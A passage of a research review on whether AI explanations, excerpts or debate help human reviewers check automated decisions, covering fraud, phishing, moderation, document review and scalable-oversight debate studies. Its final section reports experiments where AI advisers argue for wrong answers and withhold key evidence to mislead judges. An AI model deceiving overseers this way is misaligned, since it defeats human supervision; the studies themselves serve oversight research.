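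Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions. They assumed that a legitimate customer's future business is worth three times the current order, so approving the $640 camera order from earlier is worth $640 + $1,920 = $2,560 if the order is legitimate. If the analyst wrongly declines it, they assumed a 50% chance that the shop loses the sale and a 10% chance that it loses the future business, so the expected loss is $320 + $192 = $512. If the order is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, they assumed the shop loses three times its value, or $1,920, which is nearly four times the expected loss from wrongly declining a legitimate order of the same size.

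Lost revenue was 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score had made the analysts more accurate by leading them to decline fewer legitimate payments (12.0%, down from 18.7%), but declining a legitimate payment costs less than missing a fraud. They caught about 49% of the frauds with or without the score. The researchers chose the cost figures after looking at customer data and talking to the analysts. They also tried a range of other values, and none produced a significant difference.

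Still, the analysts' work probably had some value. If fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, compared with 8.9–11.6% in the experiment. With the score, the analysts lost no more money than without it and made far fewer demands on their senior colleagues.

### Explanations that slowed the analysts down

In the 2021 experiment, analysts were 6 to 9 points more accurate when they saw a LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanation with the score than when they saw the score alone, but the differences weren't significant. In the 2022 experiment, these explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy or reduce lost revenue, and they made analysts slower. Leaving out the escalation penalty, analysts spent about 42 to 49 seconds on a payment with an explanation and 38 with only the score. Lack of practice can't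 explain the slowdown, because the explanations came last, when analysts had the most practice.

The analysts caught 38–41% of the frauds when they had an explanation, compared with 49% when they had only the score. This difference wasn't significant either, since each arm had only about 75 frauds, but it is large enough to concern anyone who plans to rely on explanations.

The 2022 experiment also included two kinds of fake explanation. One listed factors picked at random from those the model used, and the other listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address or the number of cents in the price. Analysts did about as well with these as with the real explanations. They rated the fake explanations as much poorer information and felt less confident, but they didn't escalate more payments. With the real explanations, they said they were sure of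 their decision 27–36% of the time, up from 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

At least some of the analysts checked the values in the explanation against the record, which may be part of why they slowed down. In explanation-only review they couldn't make that check, so they would save that time but miss a false value unless it looked odd.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), by two of the researchers, describes a more encouraging result. Participants had to match a document to the most similar of several candidates, a stand-in for assigning academic papers to reviewers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made their decisions worse, though most participants thought they helped. The researchers then highlighted passages that were similar in the two documents, regardless of what the model had used, and participants did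 better with these than with the score alone. These highlights directed people to parts of the case that mattered for the task, so they were closer to excerpts than to explanations.

### Security analysts and the wrongly cleared email

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four per style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. They could see each alert's details, such as its source address and related events.

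| Explanation style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What would change the verdict" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with text on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The written text was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The two most accurate styles took 2.4 and 4.5 seconds longer than the text. In both, participants could open a panel to explore the system's reasoning, and they changed their first judgement more often. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the styles saved time. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the design advice preliminary.

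A larger trial comes closer to explanation-only review. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own tool for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw the tool's verdict on the main screen, with a link to a folder containing the email's files and a short explanation of the verdict. These analysts could answer from the verdict without opening the folder. The control group had the same folder but no verdict or explanation.

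Analysts who saw the verdict took 50.5 seconds per email and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The effect on errors was clearer. In each queue, Bono planted one malicious email with a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible explanation adapted to match. Analysts who saw the verdict missed this email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

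Bono's figures are enough to calculate catch rates and false alarm rates. For the control group, which never saw the verdicts, these rates measure how often the analysts' own answers differed from the verdicts.

| Tool's verdict | Group | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Saw the verdict | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| Malicious | Control | 52% | 18% | 34 points |
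| Not malicious | Saw the verdict | 54% | 14% | 40 points |
| Not malicious | Control | 83% | 35% | 48 points |

Seeing a "not malicious" verdict lowered the analysts' hit and false-alarm rates a lot, but their discrimination only a little. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in criterion, meaning that the analysts wanted more evidence before disagreeing with the tool. Each queue had 19 emails that the tool had correctly cleared and one that it had wrongly cleared. Per queue, the analysts who saw the verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms and missed about 0.29 more malicious emails. That trade is worthwhile if a missed phishing email is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Bono's scoring treated it as four times as bad, but an organisation that could lose its whole network to one such email would probably put the figure much higher.

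The tool let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from removing the emails the tool had cleared, which analysts never saw. Only 17% came from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations. The 6.5 figure holds only if the tool makes no mistakes, as was true for the 93 real emails in the sample. If it catches 80% of malicious emails, which is close to what Microsoft measured on larger samples, the gain is about five times, and one malicious email in five never reaches an analyst.

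Earlier trials of security tools reported bigger savings for the analysts themselves. Ndichu and colleagues list a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant built on GPT-4, in which novices worked 25.9% faster, and a 2023 study of a tool called HuntGPT, in which investigations took 37% less time. They warn that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that nobody has independently repeated the trial. The Copilot trial also included summarising incidents, and a language model can save time on writing summaries without making anyone quicker at checking its decisions.

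### Moderators with labelled posts

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can speed up experienced professionals. Each of 25 moderators at Snapchat judged 2,400 short posts, 800 in each of three formats. The first format showed only the post. The second also showed the general policy rule that the post was said to break. The third used coloured labels on the post to mark which words named the target and which were, for example, a dehumanising comparison.

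Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. The policy rule made no difference to their speed, but the labels saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Over 1,000 posts, which take about five hours, the labels would save 22 minutes. With the labels, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster, 52% showed no clear change and 12% were slower. All the slower ones had started with the labelled format, so they may still have been getting used to posts that were unlike their normal work.

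Accuracy didn't change, even on the posts where the labels were wrong. Calabrese and colleagues had included 10% of posts that broke no rule but came with labels or a policy rule suggesting that they did, and another 10% that broke a rule but had a faulty explanation. The moderators may have avoided over-reliance because the labels sat on top of the text, so they could hardly use the explanation without looking at the post. Bono's analysts, by contrast, could accept a verdict without opening the email. Afterwards, the moderators stressed that they still had to read the post for context.

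Calabrese and colleagues used explanations produced by people, with some deliberate mistakes added, because the best published model for the task was too unreliable at the time, scoring about 53 out of 100 on a standard measure. The 7.4% figure therefore shows how much time fairly good explanations could save, whether a person or a model produces them.

The labels combine excerpts (the marked words) with statements about them (the tags). The policy rule was a statement with no link to particular words, and showing it saved no time. Most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. A moderator who saw only the rule and not the post could not tell whether the rule applied.

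### Later timings

More recent experiments mostly find that explanations take extra time to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighted features made the second decision take 1.9 times as long, a bar chart 3.2 times and a written explanation 4.0 times. Participants took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations for very small screens, found that a structured format took less time than ordinary prose. Unlike the moderators' labels, both formats took longer than giving no explanation.

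The extra time doesn't reliably improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. After they read the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of explanation affected how much participants relied on the AI but not their accuracy. They were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone.

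These results are evidence against adding an explanation to a full screen. They are less informative about replacing the record with an explanation, because a paragraph that takes 15 seconds to read adds time to a full-screen review but could save a lot of time if reviewers read it instead of the record.

Organisations that use written explanations report that analysts like them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for spotting money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. Analysts had found charts of SHAP weights slow to interpret. When the developers added short summaries written by a language model, analysts said they could form a first idea of an alert more quickly, but the paper gives no measured time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which describes AI agents that write up fraud cases, states that its tests don't establish whether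 the write-ups shorten reviews or improve them.

Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found that only three had any evidence about human reviewers or users. One of the three tested warnings shown to members of the public.

### Hiding part of the record

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that did take information away. Thirteen people, almost none of whom had used an intrusion detection system, classified network alerts. In one condition they saw every feature of the alert. In another they saw only the features an assistant had selected as relevant, with SHAP charts of the evidence for and against each type of attack. With the shorter view they took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187, and their accuracy rose from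 65.4% to 86.5%.

A result like this would justify a shorter screen, but it rests on very few classifications. Each person classified only four alerts per condition. About 13 of the 21 percentage points of improvement came from one alert per person, chosen because it was hard for the system to classify. Nobody classified that alert correctly with all the features, while 7 of the 13 people did with only the selected features. An experienced analyst might have known which features to ignore.

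The participants also had more information than a reviewer would have in explanation-only review. They saw the actual values of the selected features, in effect an excerpt from the record, along with typical values from past alerts. The assistant didn't recommend an answer, so they couldn't simply accept one. In a third condition, they could switch between the selected features and the full set, much as in case on request. Accuracy went back to 65.4% and the time rose to 183 seconds, which erased the gains. Everyone did this condition last, so tiredness may have contributed, but participants also said that the two views sometimes suggested different answers and they weren't sure which to believe.

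## Document reviewers who see excerpts in place of full documents

Researchers who study document search have tested shorter views of documents on larger groups than the 13 people in the network-alert experiment. In some of their experiments, reviewers could not open the full document. Their results are the strongest evidence for showing reviewers less.

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's request. Finding them can be expensive when people read everything. *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, 2019) describes a review connected with Verizon's purchase of the telecoms company MCI, in which 225 lawyers worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. They reviewed about 1.6 million documents at about $8.50 per document. Keyword searches are cheaper but can miss many relevant documents. In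 a 1985 experiment, a legal team believed it had found 75% of the relevant documents when it had found 20%.

### How continuous active learning works

In continuous active learning, a model chooses each document that the reviewer judges, and learns from the answer. The version that Zhang built on works like this:

1. The software takes a written description of the topic and treats it as the first relevant document. It adds 100 random documents and provisionally labels them irrelevant, which nearly all of them will be in a large collection.
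2. It trains a simple statistical model on these examples. The model learns which words are typical of relevant documents.
3. The model scores every document that nobody has judged yet, and the software shows the reviewer the one with the highest score.
4. The reviewer marks the document relevant or irrelevant, and the software adds it to the training examples.
5. The software swaps in 100 new random documents, retrains the model and returns to step 3. This continues until the reviewer has found enough.

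Zhang changed the third step to show excerpts. The model scored every paragraph of the unjudged documents, and the reviewer saw only the paragraph with the highest score, along with the document's title and date. The reviewer's answer counted for the whole document. The model also trained on the whole document, so text the reviewer never saw still affected what the model showed next.

### Fifty people with an hour per topic

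*Effective User Interaction for High-Recall Retrieval* (2018) reports an experiment with this system, and Zhang's thesis gives the details. Fifty people, mostly science and engineering students, had an hour per topic to find as many relevant articles as they could among 1.8 million *New York Times* articles. One version of the system showed them only the paragraph. The other showed the paragraph first and let them open the article by pressing a button, which makes it a test of case on request. Everyone used both versions, on different topics. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

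| Average per topic | Excerpt only | Excerpt, with article on request |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 22.7 | 56.8 |
| Articles marked relevant | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Of these, relevant according to NIST | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| Share of all relevant articles found | 27% | 20% |
| Relevant articles that the system showed | 58.7 | 33.1 |
| Share of irrelevant articles marked relevant | 39% | 43% |

Participants worked 2.5 times as fast and found 60% more relevant articles with excerpts alone than when they also had a button to open the full document. When they had the button, they used it for 73% of their judgments. Those judgments took 52.7 seconds on average, compared with 13.2 seconds when they decided from the excerpt. They opened the full document so often that they lost most of the time an excerpt could save, whereas one worry about case on request is that reviewers won't open the file.

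The extra reading may have slightly improved their judgments. This task has no wrong predictions to catch, so the closest equivalent to a catch rate is the share of relevant articles that reviewers marked relevant, out of those they were shown. Based on the averages in the table, this was about 72% with excerpts and 80% when reviewers could also open the full article. Subtracting the share of irrelevant articles marked relevant gives a discrimination of about 33 points with excerpts and 37 with the full article available. Zhang's own measure of discrimination was also higher with the full article available, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Some of the gap may arise because faster reviewers got further down the model's ranking, where relevant articles are rarer and probably harder to recognise. When Zhang compared the first articles that participants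 marked relevant, using the same number from each version, precision was about equal.

People who saw only excerpts found more of the relevant articles because they got through more articles. They also wrongly dismissed about 16 relevant articles in an average hour, compared with about 7 for people who could open the article. These mistakes hardly mattered here, because with 1.8 million articles there was always another one to look at. They would matter more to a reviewer with a fixed set of insurance claims, who can't make up for a mistake on one claim by getting another one right.

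Only 16% of participants preferred the excerpt-only version, which worked best, while 48% preferred a version with both full articles and a search engine. Adding the search engine to the excerpt-only version reduced the number of relevant articles found from 42.3 to 33.4, because each judgment made through search took about a minute.

### The same articles, with a time limit

The previous experiment can't cleanly show how well people judge the same article from an excerpt, because faster reviewers saw more articles. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, instead gave 48 people the same 120 articles, 20 on each of six topics, half of them relevant. People saw full articles for three topics and only a paragraph of each article for the other three. They had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article before the text disappeared and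 they had to say whether it was relevant.

| View and time limit | Seconds used | Relevant articles marked relevant | Irrelevant articles marked relevant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article, 15 s | 9.3 | 64% | 30% | 69% |
| Full article, 30 s | 14.1 | 63% | 26% | 70% |
| Full article, 60 s | 21.4 | 62% | 22% | 72% |
| Excerpt, 15 s | 8.7 | 71% | 31% | 72% |
| Excerpt, 30 s | 10.4 | 66% | 27% | 71% |
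| Excerpt, 60 s | 12.7 | 66% | 24% | 73% |

Excerpts cut the average time by 29%, and people were at least as accurate with excerpts as with full documents at every time limit. The small advantage in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in relevant articles recognised was statistically significant.

These averages combine topics with very different results. People were right 80% of the time with excerpts and 63% with full articles when the topic was the use of dogs by police. They were right 62% of the time with excerpts and 70% with full articles when the topic was whether radio waves cause brain cancer. A passing mention of a police dog is easy to miss in a long article, and the excerpt shows it to the reader. Readers probably need more context to tell whether an article offers evidence about a cause of cancer.

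Rahbariasl also used a model trained on NIST's answers to pick the paragraphs. A working system wouldn't have those answers, so the model's choices were probably better than usual. In the 50-person experiment, the model had to learn from the participants' own judgments.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), a study of 60 participants, concludes that a 15-second limit or a short summary can speed up judging without significantly affecting its quality. An organisation might therefore save time by limiting how long reviewers spend on each file while still showing them all of it. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, even found that time limits improved crowdworkers' judgments, with the best results at 25–30 seconds. But a strict limit makes the work less pleasant. Rahbariasl's participants ran out of time on about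 one in five full articles under a 15-second limit, and they rated that condition the hardest. In the larger study, people preferred excerpts with a 60-second limit.

Most participants in both theses were students, but an older evaluation that Zhang describes used 51 professional information analysts. With summaries about a sixth as long as the documents, they took 33 seconds per judgment, compared with 59 for full documents. Their accuracy was 4% lower, but the difference was not significant. Most of the loss came from relevant documents whose summaries had left out the relevant part.

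### One sentence per document

Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, tested excerpts as short as one sentence on 55 topics in four collections. Software simulated the reviewer by looking up each answer in a prepared set of labels. In the best sentence-based version, the simulated reviewer was given one sentence from each document, while the model still trained on full documents. For a given number of judgments, this version found practically the same share of the relevant documents as showing the full text did.

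A sentence is also much quicker to read than a full document. Let *R* be the number of relevant documents on a topic. According to Zhang's thesis, by the time the simulated reviewer had read *R* sentences, the system had shown the reviewer 54% of the relevant documents when it displayed single sentences and 24% when it displayed full documents. After 4*R* sentences, the figures were 81% and 43%.

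Counting only sentences ignores the effort of making each decision. The researchers therefore also tried a combined measure, in which judging a document after reading *n* sentences costs

1 + *λ*(*n* − 1).

Here *λ* is the effort of reading one more sentence, relative to the effort of judging a single sentence. Single sentences did better even when *λ* was only 0.05. At that value, a judgment based on 21 sentences takes twice as much effort as one based on a single sentence.

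The simulation makes excerpts look better than they are in two ways. First, it assumes that someone with a full document reads every sentence until they reach a relevant one, and reads irrelevant documents to the end, whereas real reviewers skim. Second, it labels every sentence in an irrelevant document as irrelevant, so the simulated reviewer can never mistake the document for a relevant one because a sentence seems relevant out of context.

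### When a snippet misleads

Real reviewers make that mistake. In *Less is Less*, Kazai, Mitra and colleagues (2022) collected about 12,000 pairs of queries and web pages, using 1,000 queries from Bing's search logs. Experienced judges used each page's address, title and snippet to rate its relevance on a five-point scale, then opened the page and rated it again.

The snippet was not enough in 48% of cases. Judges changed their rating after seeing the full page in about 28% of all cases, and in another 20% they said they had needed the page to confirm it. The ratings they changed had been too high 54% of the time and too low 46%. Agreement between judges also rose from 0.44 with snippets to 0.53 with full pages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

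Judges most often needed to see the full page for long queries, rare queries and questions. They needed it less when someone was looking for a particular website, since the address and title are nearly enough to identify it. When judging from the snippet, they tended to overrate pages for long or rare queries and underrate them for questions, perhaps because the snippet didn't show that the page had the answer. A longer excerpt doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate, since longer snippets made overrating more likely.

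For 72% of the overrated pages, judges could not highlight any passage that explained why they had lowered their rating. Of these pages, 76% lacked one of the search terms, so a missing term accounted for about 55% of all overrated pages. Judges can't tell from an excerpt what the rest of the page leaves out.

Excerpts also work badly when the answer depends on the balance of a whole text. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested this with film reviews that a model had labelled positive or negative. People saw only the words the model had selected as the basis for its label, and had to predict that label, whether or not it was correct. With 10% of the text, people predicted the label correctly 61% of the time, slightly less often than with the same amount of randomly chosen text (63%). Their performance levelled off only when they saw about 40%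 of the review.

An excerpt from a film review may not show the reviewer's overall opinion, since a review can praise the acting and still pan the film. Relevance is simpler to judge from an excerpt in the 50-person experiment, because participants were told to mark an article relevant if any part of it was. One relevant paragraph is therefore enough, whatever the rest of the article says.

### Why the result may not carry over to explanations

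The strongest passage is enough for finding relevant documents because nothing elsewhere in a document can make a relevant paragraph irrelevant. But most decisions that organisations review are more like the film review. In the camera order, an excerpt of the most suspicious lines would leave out the December parcel.

The participants also read the article's own words, with no argument for a verdict, so they could judge the paragraph without deciding whether to believe the model. A reviewer who works from an explanation relies on the system's account of the case. In experiments where judges couldn't read the underlying text, quoted snippets helped them but arguments did not.

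Mistakes also do less harm in document search than in reviews of automated decisions. In many legal and medical reviews, a senior person checks everything that the first reviewer marked relevant, so passing on an irrelevant document wastes some of that person's time but does little other harm. In the 50-person experiment, reviewers who saw only excerpts would have passed on about 56 irrelevant articles per topic, compared with about 32 for reviewers who could open the article. (The true numbers may be lower, because the researchers counted as irrelevant any article that NIST had not assessed.) Nobody rechecks the documents that the first reviewer dismissed, and one missing document can matter a great deal in a lawsuit, but wrongly upholding the denial of an insurance claim harms a particular person every time.

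In continuous active learning, the model combines the reviewer's answers. One wrong label among 100 changes the model's word weights only slightly, so it will suggest much the same documents next as it would have without the error. When a reviewer checks a finished decision, their answer settles that case, and their other answers do nothing to correct a mistake in it.

An organisation could also pool reviewers' answers to look for patterns. If reviewers rejected 30% of the decisions that cited a late hour and only 5% of the rest, the late-hour rule would be worth checking, even if many of those rejections were mistaken. But pooling would not reveal a fact that the explanations always leave out.

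## Judges who answer questions about a text they cannot read

A single paragraph can show that an article is relevant, but it often isn't enough to tell why a character in a story did something, because a later scene may reveal a different motive. AI safety researchers have used questions like this in a series of experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers imitate that gap in knowledge by giving advisers a text that the judge can't read or has no time to read.

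Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a collection of long passages with hard multiple-choice questions. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) reports that a story takes about 20 minutes to read and that people with no time limit get about 90% of the questions right. Researchers usually keep only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The judge gets short arguments and quotations from the story, which researchers hope can replace the 20 minutes of reading.

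### Quotations helped and arguments didn't

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the passages and argue for one answer to each question. They wrote up to 500 characters per argument and supported it with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

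The 194 judges were crowdworkers with 90 seconds per question. They could open the whole passage in every version of the experiment, but they did not have time to read it.

| What judges had for 90 seconds | Accuracy, by type of question | Median seconds used |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 63–70% | 69 |
| Passage and quotations for both answers | 72–74% | 54 |
| Passage, quotations and arguments for both answers | 68–72% | 57 |

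Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, and saved judges about 15 seconds. Clicking a quotation scrolled the passage to it, so some of the benefit may have come from finding the right page faster. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding the arguments misleading. These 21 were about as accurate as the judges who used the arguments.

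These writers hadn't replied to each other, so nobody challenged a misleading argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes per judgment, could again consult the passage, and could decline to answer. With the passage and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. After the researchers changed the rewards to encourage abstaining when unsure, the judges were wrong 13–14% of the time with or without arguments. The arguments made no significant difference under either set of rewards.

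### Taking the text away

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed judges only what advisers wrote and quoted from a story. Nineteen people, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns as advisers and judges. In a debate, two advisers who had read the story argued for different answers. In the comparison, which the researchers call "consultancy", one adviser argued for a single answer, which had a 50% chance of being wrong. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Quotations from the story were highlighted and limited to 500 characters per round.

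*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human advisers with GPT-4-Turbo. The study used 21 human judges and also tested AI judges. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified.

| Advisers and judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human advisers, human judges | 84% | 74% | – |
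| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 advisers, human judges | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo advisers, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo advisers, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did nearly as well as people who had read the story, who would answer at least 89% of such questions correctly. The advisers' arguments totaled at most 900 words, which takes less than four minutes to read at 250 words per minute.

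The evidence for debate is weaker in the earlier experiment. Debate's 10-point advantage with human advisers was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it had no advantage with GPT-4. The main reason seems to be that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. It fooled judges 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, whereas human advisers fooled them 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues made arguments more persuasive by having models write up to 32 versions of each and using another model to pick the most convincing. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser, because the adviser's arguments for wrong answers improved more than its arguments for right ones. Models have become much better at arguing since GPT-4, so the results with human advisers are probably the better guide to a single adviser today.

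### The spy and the invoice

Michael and colleagues print several sessions in full, including a debate and a single-adviser session on the same question about the story "The Cool War". Pashkov, a Soviet spy, is in Stockholm to kidnap an American colonel and take his place. The question is why he sells ammunition to two Cuban agents while he is there. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

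The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer and had an excellent quotation to support it. Pashkov tells the Cubans as he offers them the goods, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The line is really in the text, and it sounds as if he is admitting his motive.

The story also contains a trick that changes what the line means. During the sale, Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table. He later leaves it in a stolen car at the hospital where he goes to kidnap the colonel. The authorities arrest the Cubans, who complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them.

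The judge questioned the adviser skeptically over 11 rounds, at one point asking what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The adviser mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested with weapons, but said the other answer would be hard to defend and described the Cubans as Pashkov's captured partners. The adviser didn't mention the stolen car, the planted invoice or the complaint about being framed. The adviser had quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but it means little to someone who doesn't know where the invoice ends up. The judge also asked for the story's opening and closing lines, which didn't help, and ended up giving the wrong answer a 60% chance, adding that the adviser might be hiding something.

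In the debate, the judge also leaned towards the wrong answer at first, giving it 70% after reading the line about a disturbance. But the opponent had already quoted the arrest and the complaint, and in the third round quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer.

Someone who has never heard of the invoice in the car has no reason to ask about it, and the same is true of the December parcel in the camera order.

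This kind of omission was the main cause of mistakes with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong judgments, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of wrong judgments, and in only 14% had the judge gone along with an adviser who had no plausible evidence. They point out that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

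### Why judges did better than in 2022

Longer exchanges are one possible reason. Parrish and colleagues stopped after one or two turns, whereas the debates between humans in 2023 averaged 2.7 rounds and could always continue, so an adviser who lied risked being exposed in the next round. A quarter of the wrong judgments in those debates came from judges who stopped too early, after a single round. But length doesn't seem to matter much for AI judges, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

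Asking questions didn't help much either. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript.

Parrish and colleagues' judges also had genuine quotations, along with the passage to check them against. Genuine quotations matter more when the text is hidden, because an adviser could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Accuracy fell when the advisers could only argue. It was highest when they could only quote, and adding arguments to the quotations lowered it both in debates and with a single adviser. Parrish and colleagues saw the same pattern in people. Of the human judges who told Khan and colleagues how they decided, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

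An opponent helps mainly by bringing in evidence for the other answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated this from the effect of rebuttal, using an AI judge that couldn't see the story:

| What the AI judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 68% |
| One adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
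| One adviser for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. Seven of those points came from reading a case for each answer, written by advisers who had not seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, which allowed no rebuttal, gave the same accuracy as two-round debates, though the AI debaters may have been poor at rebuttal. In "The Cool War", the opponent also contributed mostly new evidence.

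The later experiments also made a different comparison. The 2022 work tested whether arguments helped judges who already had a passage and good quotations, and they didn't. The later experiments tested whether judges do better with two opposing accounts than with one account that is wrong half the time, and they usually do. Both findings can be true. None of the later experiments gave human judges the quotations without the arguments, so the high scores in debates may be due more to the quotations than to the debating.

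### Newer tests without a hidden story

Recent experiments have moved from stories to factual claims, where judges already have opinions and there is no hidden text to quote. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence in their wrong answers rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

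*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in all, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy barely changed with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Debate seems to lead people to the truth much less reliably when they have no checkable evidence than it did in the debates about stories.

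AI judges had mixed results in the same study. When the researchers gave them no prior beliefs to adopt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

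### A reviewer who hears from one system

Someone who reviews a decision from its explanation alone is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The system has picked an answer, the explanation supports it, and nobody argues for a different one. The experiments therefore give a rough idea of how often such a reviewer will catch a wrong decision, at least when the explanation comes with verified quotations.

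With human advisers, judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers. If the advisers were wrong in half the sessions, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges also rejected about 12% of the right answers, which gives a discrimination of 48 points. The same calculation for Khan and colleagues' judges gives 56 points. Both are higher than the 40 points of the good quick reviewer in the earlier worked example.

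The judges' discrimination is also high enough to make the short view worthwhile as a first step. Suppose reading the advisers' account takes 3.6 minutes, reading the story takes 20, and 5% of answers are wrong. By the earlier formula, discrimination must then exceed (3.6 / 20) / 0.95, or about 19 points. The judges should still escalate the answers they reject rather than overturn them, because if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, they would reject 30 wrong answers and about 114 right ones.

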